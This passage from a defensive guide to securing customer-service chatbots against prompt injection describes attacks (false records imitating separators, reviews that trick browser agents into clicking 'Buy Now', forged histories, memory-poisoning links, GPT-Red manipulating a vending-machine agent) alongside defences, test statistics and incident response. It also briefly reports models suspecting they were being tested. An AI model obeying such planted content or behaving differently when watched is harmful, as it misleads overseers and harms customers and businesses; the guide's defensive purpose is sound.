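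*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses these designs mathematically and supports the basic idea, but it also identifies gaps. In its version of the dual-LLM pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Without CaMeL's records, the quarantined model could also copy private notes into a reply that the plan sent out. Even with those records, the plan's choice of next step could reveal what the notes contained if it depended on the quarantined model's answer. CaMeL has a stricter mode for this problem, which the analysis did not cover.

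*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a model cannot always plan its steps without seeing the untrusted content. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that fixed plans sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. This is a serious objection for a general-purpose agent, but it matters less for a shop's chatbot because a refund follows much the same steps every time.

### False data in a genuine-looking record

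A fixed plan also gives little protection if the model mistakes an attacker's data for the company's own. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested this by imitating the layout of the records that agents read. In an email record, for example, the mail system supplies the sender's name and the sender writes the message. An attacker can write a message that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a false sender. Ordinary software accepts only exact separators between records, but a model may accept even imperfect imitations. De Ceukelaire's fake refund approval worked in a similar way.

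In one demonstration, a product review imitated the labels that browser agents give to buttons. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on three agents, including Claude in Chrome, which asked for permission to click but did not say which button. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave buttons random labels that the attacker could not predict.

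Choi and colleagues also tested planted instructions and false data against leading defences. The instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. They concluded that neither plan-then-execute nor the dual-LLM pattern prevents false-data attacks. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, can prevent them if the company writes detailed policies. A shop should therefore accept refund approvals only from its own staff system, even if an emailed approval looks official.

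### Separating customers' text from the company's

Most website chatbots are much simpler than CaMeL. Their owners should first make sure that the server protects the conversation history against forgery and that the software puts retrieved text in the tool role. These measures make attacks harder, but instructions planted in a review can still manipulate the chatbot.

The company can also keep customers' text out of the knowledge base. Kaya and colleagues built a content separator, UGCBuster, that uses the structure of web pages to find it:

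1. The program groups the text on a page by its position in the page's HTML code.
2. A language model looks for signs that customers wrote a group of text, such as usernames, dates or a series of questions and answers.
3. The program finds the larger section of the page that contains this text and merges overlapping sections.
4. It gives the owner a list of the sections, with examples and a confidence score for each.

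The owner can then exclude these sections or handle them more strictly. The researchers checked the separator by hand on three pages from each of ten real shopping sites, some with outdated or irregular code. It consistently found the right sections, made one false identification, and cost about $0.05 per page on average.

The test measured how well the program found customers' text, not whether an attacker could write a review that it would miss. Outsiders' text can also reach the assistant through guest articles, social media feeds and support requests. On a marketplace, sellers also write the main product descriptions, which may not look like customer content. If the shop excludes reviews, the assistant can no longer answer questions about them. If customers value those answers, the shop can process each review separately, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest.

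A system prompt that names the permitted subjects and prohibits likely abuse helps protect against off-topic requests, but such prompts did little to protect tools in the plugin tests.

### Restricting tools in code

Kaya and colleagues therefore had a language model strengthen the instructions for each tool. It added general rules, such as ignoring any message that tries to change how the assistant uses the tool, and specific ones, such as posting notices only to the channel and on the topics the company had chosen. When the researchers repeated their experiments, attack success rates fell by 40% to 75%.

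That is a good result for a few sentences of text, but many attacks still worked. If an attack had succeeded 38% of the time, a reduction of this size would lower that to about 10% to 23%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The malicious Slack notice in those tests was possible because the model chose both the channel and the topic. Ordinary code can block it completely by fixing the channel and accepting only topics from a short list, so the model has no way to include the link.

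The same approach works for customer accounts. Louck and colleagues built a defence for shopping agents in which the model has no access to the user's identifier. The software takes the identity from the current session, so the model cannot request another customer's payment details. In their tests, this measure and the comparison of the basket with the displayed listing together blocked two of three types of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases. To guard against false statements that these checks miss, the software asked the user to confirm spending that the original request had not authorised.

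Checks like these work only if someone sets the limits. Google's payment protocol AP2 can restrict what an agent may buy, but one of its sample shopping agents left the list of restrictions empty, and the software reported no violations when the list was empty. A company should configure its tools to refuse an action when a limit is missing.

David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule taken from a discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who posts a review isn't allowed to issue refunds, so a model reading the review should not be able to issue them either.

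Another rule limits which abilities an assistant can combine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) describes Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these in a session without human approval. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security, considers both ideas useful but warns that some attacks work with only two of the three. Fogel also describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it included everything the attack needed. The company therefore has to restrict what each approved tool can do, as well as which tools the model can use.

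Human approval helps with rare, expensive actions, but people who have to approve everything soon stop reading carefully. The approval message should come from ordinary software and show the exact action, amount and recipient. If the model writes the message, it may repeat the attacker's false explanation.

### What filters can catch

An input filter checks messages and documents for attacks before the model reads them. It can stop crude attempts with little effort, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. It describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that took the form of a polite, ordinary-looking work email and succeeded half the time in testing. To stop such an email,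 a filter would have to recognise that its claims were false, often without the information needed to check them.

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat them. The proof does not help anyone find that prompt, so filters can still make attacks harder. This limit comes from the ambiguity of language, which does not affect code that checks whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer.

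Output filters are more reliable when they check something specific. A shop can block computer code, remove links to other websites and compare every price in a reply with its records. It should also block images from outside addresses, because loading one can send private information to an attacker. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in a conversation, a similar check either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the transfer. A company still has to test how many attacks its filters miss and how many genuine customers they block.

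### Will better models solve the problem?

In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection might never be completely preventable. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared it to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reports. Google's security documentation for AP2, quoted by Louck and colleagues, calls preventing such attacks "infeasible". All three agree that companies need other safeguards for now, but they may disagree about how far future models can replace those safeguards.

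OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee, but says that using one may not always be practical or affordable. It has some evidence that its models are improving. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against a group of defending models. It rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used the attacker in training GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitated the model's private reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of normal ability.

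Indirect attacks remained more successful. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). If every indirect attempt independently had the remaining 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This only illustrates how small rates add up, because real attempts are not independent and most attackers are less skilled than a developer's test system.

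GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The machine's minimum price was $0.50 for every item. A minimum based on each item's cost and a check on who had placed the order would have prevented most of the harm, even with the same model.

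Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder but still advises against systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. He thinks a more skilled attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant failed. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language models in August 2026.

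The right defence for a company depends on what an attacker could make the assistant do. A better model may be enough to prevent jokes about the company, since an occasional failure does little harm. Refunds and account changes need limits in code, because an attacker can keep trying and each success costs money. Code is less useful against false product information, but a more sceptical model helps. Claude Opus 5's 1% failure rate in the shopping tests suggests that developers can make models much more sceptical.

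### A shop assistant that issues refunds

A hypothetical shop has an assistant that answers product questions and issues refunds. For product questions, software takes prices and stock levels from the shop's records and displays them directly. The model can write freely about the products, using approved descriptions that it receives under the tool role. A separate model without tools sorts reviews into fixed categories. Before a reply reaches the customer, a filter removes outside links, computer code and any price that does not match the records.

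The refund process gives the model much less freedom:

1. The customer logs in, and the server identifies the account. The model never handles the account number.
2. The model recognises that the customer wants a refund. Software then shows the customer's recent orders, and the customer selects an item and a reason from menus.
3. Code checks that the order belongs to the account, that the return period has not ended and that nobody has already refunded the item. It takes the amount from the payment record.
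4. Software displays the item, the amount and the original payment card, and the customer confirms.
5. Code automatically refunds up to $50 to that card. It sends larger claims to staff, along with any that would exceed the customer's monthly limit or the shop's daily limit of $1,000.
6. The customer receives a fixed message with the result.

Different parts of this design deal with different attacks:

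| Attack | What stops or limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A customer claims that a manager approved a $500 refund | The amount comes from the payment record and approvals from the staff system | The conversation uses some tokens |
| A visitor forges earlier messages | The server keeps the history | The visitor can still try ordinary messages |
| A review tells the assistant to refund everyone | The model that reads reviews has no tools | The review may end up in the wrong categories |
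| Several fake reviews call a product dangerous | The shop checks the accounts behind the reviews | Some customers may avoid a safe product |
| A visitor asks for a poem mocking the shop | The system prompt limits the subject | The model may occasionally comply |
| A customer falsely reports a broken bottle | The refund limits cap the loss | The shop may pay up to $50 for a false claim |

The false report about the bottle isn't prompt injection, and a human employee might believe it too. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the same kinds of controls as a human one, such as a maximum refund. Under this shop's daily limit, even many dishonest customers together could take no more than $1,000 a day in automatic refunds. But they could use up the limit on purpose, and honest customers would then have to wait for staff.

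The menus will also frustrate some honest customers, such as someone who received the wrong bottle and wants to keep it at a lower price. The assistant should pass these cases to an employee rather than negotiate. If the same request keeps coming up, the shop can add it to the menu with its own checks and limits.

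## Testing how often attacks succeed

The refund limits in that design should cap the shop's losses, but the owner will not know whether they work until someone attacks the assistant to test them. A company can run most of these tests itself at little cost. Deciding what to count is harder, as is avoiding concluding too much from a good result.

### Defining failure before the test

Staff should begin with specific failures that would harm this company, because "resists manipulation" gives a tester nothing to count. For each failure, they write down in advance what counts as a success for the attacker. The shop's list might start like this:

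| Failure | The attacker succeeds if | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant names a rival as better | It recommends the rival's product, but does not do so when asked the same question without the attack | The replies |
| It promises a refund | It offers money that the shop's terms do not allow | The reply and the refund terms |
| It emails a stranger | A message goes to an address that is not on the customer's account | The mail server's log |
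| It refunds the wrong person | Money leaves the shop for an order the customer did not place | The payment records |

The first row needs these control runs because a tester who skips them will blame the attack for some of the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

### Testing the complete assistant

The tester should attack a full copy of the assistant, with its real system prompt, plugin, tools and filters, but with invented customers and a mailbox the company owns. In Kaya and colleagues' plugin study, injected messages got models to do unauthorised tasks, such as coding, in 25% to 100% of cases when the plugin broke the boundaries between roles, and in 0% to 25% when it kept them. Testing only the model would have missed the higher range.

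Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, found that the rest of the software matters for shopping agents too. Their benchmark, StakeBench, published in June, sorts attacks by who is harmed: the shopper, a seller or the marketplace. The agents shopped for a user on a simulated marketplace. In the main tests, attackers could write only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as in reviews, ratings and product details. For comparison, the researchers ran direct attacks, which changed the user's own request.

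They wrote 22 attack templates covering 12 kinds of harm and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. Two browser agents, each running on two different models, went through every case three times, for a total of 3,168 runs. These are the results for the indirect attacks:

| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | Shopper's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 42% | 23% |
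| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 37% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53% | 19% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 45% |

Both models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison between rows is still useful. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in one agent and by only one point in the other, so nobody could have predicted the effect from the model alone. Direct attacks succeeded 77% to 92% of the time.

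Attacks on sellers, such as distorted ratings or malicious cancellations, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the shopper's task in more than a third. Attacks on shoppers succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in only 19% of runs. Many of the targeted shoppers would have received what they asked for and had no reason to complain, so a company that checks only whether customers' tasks were completed would miss the attack. Wang and colleagues also describe harm to the marketplace as a near-universal by-product, partly because they assigned at least one marketplace harm to every indirect attack on a shopper or seller.

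Two smaller experiments are useful for designing tests. In the first, one group of attacks on BrowserUse succeeded 71% of the time when the agent started at the shop's home page and 97% when it started at the planted instruction. From the home page, the agent often failed at the shopping before it reached the instruction. Testers should try both starting points, because a more competent assistant will reach the planted text more often. In the second, instructions to buy a different product from the same category worked in 71% to 79% of runs, compared with 28% to 31% for a product from another category. Testers should therefore plant instructions to do something close to what the customer wants.

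GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and about 91% of its verdicts matched those of human reviewers. This is accurate enough to distinguish a 42% success rate from a 69% one, but not to measure a rate near 1%. If a judging model wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successful attacks, 300 runs will produce about six false successes. A person should read every reply the model marks as a success, along with a sample of those it marks as failures.

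### How many runs are enough

Even ten refusals in a row say less than most people expect. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

| Runs without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
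| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. At the invented prices used earlier for the AI bill, 300 ordinary questions would cost about $3.30, so the main expense is the time staff spend reading replies.

The table applies only to the attacks tested. Running one message 300 times gives a precise success rate for that message but almost no information about a differently worded one. Running 30 different attacks ten times each tests a wider range, but the overall rate is less certain than it would be with 300 independent runs, because runs of the same attack tend to give the same result.

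Large numbers of attacks can also be less varied than they look. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks against a small model, and the other produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other failed on 11. This gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute it to tools repeatedly rewording a trick once they find one that works. When a supplier says its assistant has survived thousands of attacks, the buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

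### Attackers who try again

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 10% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A company that saw no successes in 300 test runs could still have a 1% rate, which would give someone who tries 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a November 2025 test by the security company Gray Swan found that very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, about 38% would have succeeded within ten and 99% within 100. Some tasks were probably so well protected that none of the attacks worked.

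An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than the formula suggests. Someone who sees that the assistant refuses discounts but discusses delivery problems will ask for compensation next, so the 1% success rate measured with a fixed list no longer applies. In the work Help Net Security describes, off-the-shelf attacks on two hardened small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Those tasks were known weak spots, so part of the difference comes from the choice of task, but a test that uses only a fixed list will usually make the assistant look safer than it is.

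The company should therefore also let a person or another model adapt the attack after seeing each reply, with perhaps 100 tries for each failure on the list. It should record how many tries the first success took. If the tester never succeeds, the company has learned only that this tester could not do it in 100 tries. That is weaker evidence than a 1% limit on the true success rate, but the test is closer to what an attacker would do.

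### Judging a filter by its false alarms

A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine chats sounds accurate. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 genuine chats and 10 attacks a day:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks | 9 | 1 |
| 10,000 genuine chats | 100 | 9,900 |

The filter raises 109 alarms a day, of which 9 are real and 100 (about 92%) are false. Checking them at three minutes each takes more than five hours a day, and staff will soon stop looking closely when so few alarms are real. If the filter blocks chats automatically, the company turns away 100 honest customers a day along with the nine attackers.

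Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching the last attack. A filter that flags 0.1% of genuine chats and still catches nine attacks would raise 19 alarms, nearly half of them real. The company could also run the original filter only when the assistant is about to use a tool. If 500 genuine chats a day reach that point, about five would trigger a false alarm. The filter would then miss attacks that only produce embarrassing text, but that may be acceptable.

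Measuring a filter's false-alarm rate takes many genuine chats. A filter that flags none of 300 genuine chats could still have a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 chats a day. The company should therefore test it on at least 3,000 past chats, including some with angry customers and people who paste in long emails.

The tester should also check whether the agent still completes the customer's task during an attack. Help Net Security reports that in one test, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the hardened model did alone, so it would have looked like the better choice if only blocked attacks were counted. But PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged, including information the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16% of its users' real tasks.

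### How current models score

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Independent results have also become easier to find since Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a separate report for each model it has tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst prompt-injection results, while Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder give results from an earlier round of Gray Swan's tests:

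| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | 94.3% | December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |

iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind Google's in December but gives no figure for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a 64.7% success rate against Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. A company choosing between Gemini 4 and Nemotron learns something important from these numbers. A company choosing between Argon and Carbon does not, because a gap of 0.2 points is too small to matter.

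The July and December rows may not be comparable, since Gray Swan updates its attacks. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. Models that contestants had targeted tend to score worse, because people wrote the attacks for them. Test conditions also differ, since Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard blocking filters but without its special prompt-injection safeguards, while other developers' public services may have had extra protection.

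The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable than GPT-5.6 Luna, with attack success rates of 3.77% and 2.94%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most resistant of the GPT-5.6 models. The 97.13% resistance that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol cannot be compared with the table either, because the tests differ. PromptArmor, a security company, describes *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, as the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

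The success rate of attacks on the same model also varies with its task. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries.

For a company deploying a model, the largest gap in these tests is that they leave out some of the harms it faces. The scenarios Anthropic describes involve stolen data, destroyed files, compromised systems and unintended payments. A model that resists all of these attacks may still recommend a rival because of a fake review, or promise a refund to a persistent customer. Published scores can help a company shortlist models, but it has to run its own tests for the failures it wants to prevent.

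Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company can make its tests less obvious by adapting real conversations, with customers' details removed, and giving test accounts ordinary names.

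### Retesting after a change

Newer models are not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the card had a reassuring headline but reported weaker protection against prompt injection. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted them before release, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

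A new model, system prompt, plugin or tool is a reason to retest, as is a change to the knowledge base. If the developer allows it, the company should also fix the exact model version so that the model doesn't change without notice. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) recommends isolating one variable at a time. If the company replaces its model and rewrites its prompt at the same time, it won't be able to tell which change caused a worse result.

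Small differences between versions are hard to interpret. A rise from 2 successes in 100 runs to 6 could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a real rise from 2% to 6% takes about 400 runs of each version. Staff do not need that many runs to act on the most serious failures. If the assistant emails a stranger even once, the attack is possible, and the company should block it in code before running the test again.

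The shop should keep one fixed set of attacks for comparing versions and also test new ones from its own logs and published incidents. It should hide some of the new attacks from the staff who write the prompt, because they might otherwise block only the exact wording used in the test.

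## Confirming and responding to a suspected attack

A company often first learns of an incident from a stranger's screenshot, which is easy to fake. Staff can respond in a fixed order: confirm what happened, contain the damage, trace the cause, remove it, check that it has gone and inform the people affected. They should change the order when waiting would cost money. For example, if refunds are going to strangers, they should block refunds before investigating. Legal deadlines for informing people can also start well before the repair is finished.

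### Did the assistant write it?

In April 2026, posts claimed that McDonald's assistant would debug Python code for free. Fast Company reports that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so the many posts amounted to one piece of evidence. Grok then presented the story as fact in a trending news summary on X. The denial is also weakly supported, because it relies on one unnamed source who described McDonald's investigation.

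The Chipotle case is harder to settle. In March, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated a LinkedIn post about the chain's assistant, Pepper, as genuine and reported that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. The post's author heads Docket, which CX Foundation lists as a supplier of tools for testing AI agents. Chipotle said the post was Photoshopped and that Pepper could not write code.

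Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicts this, reporting that Pepper did write code and that the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with its server. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to a coding program, and Chipotle changed its product to stop him.

The viral image could be fake even if Pepper could write code, but Gizmodo's report conflicts with Chipotle's broader claim that Pepper could not code. A working coding tool would be much better evidence than a screenshot, though the report relies heavily on the developers' account. Chipotle's server logs could probably show whether Pepper could code, because the tool would have sent its coding requests through the same server.

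A company that keeps complete logs can check a screenshot within hours:

1. Staff save the post and ask its author for the time, the channel and any conversation number.
2. They search the logged replies for an unusual phrase from the screenshot, covering every channel and several days on either side.
3. If they find the reply, they open the full context the model received.
4. If they don't, they send marked test messages through the website, the app and directly to the server, and confirm that the log records all of them.

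If the chat log is complete and doesn't contain the reply shown in the screenshot, the screenshot is probably fake. Failing to reproduce the reply is weaker evidence of a fake, because the assistant may produce it only occasionally, or the company may have changed the model since the screenshot was taken.

Storing full contexts takes little space. The ordinary question in the earlier cost example used 3,500 tokens, or about 14 kilobytes of English text. At 10,000 requests a day, a month of logs would take up about 4 gigabytes. The logs will contain personal data, so the company should limit who can read them and delete them after a set period.

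A false claim can do harm even if the company disproves it. The Restaurant Business article *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem* describes a post that falsely claimed someone had recorded Chipotle's chief executive promising to raise prices because many customers had high incomes. People reshared the post 12,000 times, and Fox News and the New York Post ran negative headlines. No chatbot was involved, and nobody has published an estimate of lost sales.

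Claims about an assistant can also attract real abuse. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that he got the idea for his tool from seeing other posts go viral, and he published instructions for doing the same to the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Even if a screenshot is fake, a company should therefore test whether the trick works. Publicly stating "we searched these dates and found no such reply" is safer than stating "our assistant cannot do this", because one genuine example would disprove the second.

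### Switching off all or part of the assistant

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the assistant | All new replies and actions | Harm from earlier replies, use of stolen keys | All automated help |
| Remove its tools | Refunds, emails and account changes | Insults, false promises and false product facts | Tasks the assistant used to complete |
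| Fall back to fixed answers without a model | Replies written by the model, tool use | Errors in the fixed answers | Help with unusual questions |

CX Foundation suggests that an incident is a minor embarrassment unless it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. By that standard, a mocking poem rarely justifies switching the assistant off. After a false safety warning, staff should switch to fixed answers about the affected product, and after an unauthorised account change, they should remove the assistant's tools immediately. If they cannot tell what the attacker controls, they should switch the whole assistant off.

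Turning the assistant off can be expensive. Suppose it handles 10,000 chats a day, and a fifth of those customers phone instead. At six minutes a call, the company needs 200 extra hours of staff time a day. Fixed answers to the most common questions would avoid many of these calls, but someone has to write them before an incident.

The off switch has to work on the server. Dezendorf's tool bypassed the chat window, so hiding the window would not have stopped it. Adding "do not use tools" to the system prompt is not enough either, because an attacker may already be able to override the prompt.

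Before changing anything, staff should copy the logs, the live system prompt, the saved memories and the knowledge base. They should also stop the assistant from saving new memories and pause any automatic scraping of web pages. Staff should cancel any unfinished action the attacker has started, such as a refund or password reset.

Legal action is unlikely to contain an attack quickly. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, told Gizmodo that using a public chatbot for free coding was like taking too many free samples at Costco. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, thought Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use but would struggle to quantify the damage. She saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to copy the method.

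### Tracing the cause

The same false answer can have several causes, which leave different records:

| Cause | What staff would find |
|---|---|
| The user manipulated the assistant | The instruction is in messages the user typed |
| The user forged the history | The model received earlier messages that the server never sent |
| Someone planted content | A retrieved passage or tool result contains the claim, and others who ask about the subject may get it too |
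| Someone altered a memory | The claim is in one account's saved memories and returns in new conversations |
| Someone changed the system prompt | The prompt differs from the approved version, and many customers are affected from the same moment |
| The model made an ordinary error | The context contains nothing that explains the answer |

For each reply, the log needs to include the whole context with its role labels, the source of each retrieved passage and memory, the prompt and model versions, and all tool calls with their results. It should also record whether the conversation began with a link that filled in the user's message, because otherwise someone who clicked a malicious link looks like the attacker.

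An assistant's behavior can change suddenly for many customers without an attack. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its "mother" without being asked. According to CX Foundation, Woolworths thought its own attempts to make Olive more personable were the likely cause, and removed that part of the script. From the outside, this could have looked like tampering with the system prompt, but a record of who changed the script and why would quickly rule that out.

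Staff can test a suspected cause by replaying the conversation on a copy of the assistant with its tools disconnected. They send the saved context 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the suspicious passage. If the false claim appears in 15 of the replies with the passage and in none without it, the passage is almost certainly the cause. If the claim still appears after they remove every suspicious part, they should consider an ordinary error or, if the company has fine-tuned the model, poisoned training data.

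Many small companies cannot do this because their plugin hides the evidence. Kaya and colleagues found eight plugins that did not check conversation histories. The dashboards of all eight omitted forged messages and kept showing the assistant's original greeting when an attacker had replaced or deleted it, so an owner would see a normal-looking conversation that differed from the one the model received. Only three of the eight left the forged messages visible in the model developer's logs.

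Evidence of planted content was almost as hard to find. Thirteen plugins did not show the retrieved passages in their dashboards, and eight of those did not show them in the developer's logs either. About 11,000 websites had one of those eight installed in April 2025. Before an incident, owners should ask their supplier for a full record of one test conversation, because a supplier that doesn't store this information can't recover it later.

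### Searching email and chat for poisoned links

A company whose staff use assistants with memory can also look for links that carry hidden requests to remember a brand. Microsoft published searches for its own security software, which work like this:

1. The search collects links to major assistants from staff email, Teams messages or a record of clicked links.
2. It extracts the ready-written request from each link and converts it into readable text.
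3. It flags the link if the request contains any of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation or cite.

The sample searches cover a week, and staff can extend them to 30 days. The email and Teams searches show only that someone received a link. The click search shows who followed one, but it requires Safe Links, a Microsoft feature that checks links when people click them. None of the searches shows whether the assistant saved anything, so staff have to check the user's saved memories next.

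Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate, but such common words are likely to flag many innocent links. Links that ask the assistant to summarize an article on the future of rail travel or to cite its sources would both match. Staff could flag only links that contain both a word about saving and a word about trust, but this would miss some of the worst ones. The sales pitch that Microsoft quotes as one of its most aggressive examples contains "remember" but none of the words about trust. It is better to review links with both kinds of words first and the rest later.

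The searches also miss requests in other languages and buttons that people click on ordinary websites. Microsoft suggests applying the same method to browser histories and web traffic logs, which would catch some of those clicks. None of these searches would find a memory planted by a document, because it leaves no such link.

### Removing every copy

Deleting a malicious review from a website may not remove it from the assistant. Most of the RAG plugins Kaya and colleagues studied keep a searchable copy of the site's text with an outside service, such as Pinecone or OpenAI. Until the plugin updates that copy, the assistant can still retrieve the deleted review. Stored passages can overlap, so the same sentence may be in two of them. Staff should therefore delete every stored passage from the source page, then add the clean version.

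The assistant may also have saved the false claim in its stored memories about customers or in summaries of earlier conversations. If the software recorded each memory's source, staff can delete these entries without erasing genuine preferences. They should also remove the claim from cached answers and from any backups that someone might later restore.

Deleting the page and the training examples doesn't remove what a fine-tuned model learned from them, so the company has to return to an earlier model or retrain. One of the 17 plugins uses scraped pages only for fine-tuning. If the attack involved the system prompt or an account, staff should restore the approved version and replace any stolen passwords or keys, or the intruder could make the change again.

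To recheck the assistant, staff ask the original question in several wordings, using both a new account and a copy of an affected one. They should read the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because the assistant may still be retrieving the false passage even if it answered correctly this time. They can then restart scraping and check again after the next update, in case the update restores the false passage. They should turn the assistant's tools back on last, with low limits at first.

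### Eurostar's overlooked warning

Outsiders sometimes find a flaw before anyone exploits it, but a company must read their report to benefit. The security firm Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar about its chatbot on 11 June 2025, using the address the train operator published for such reports. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar did not answer that email or a reminder a week later.

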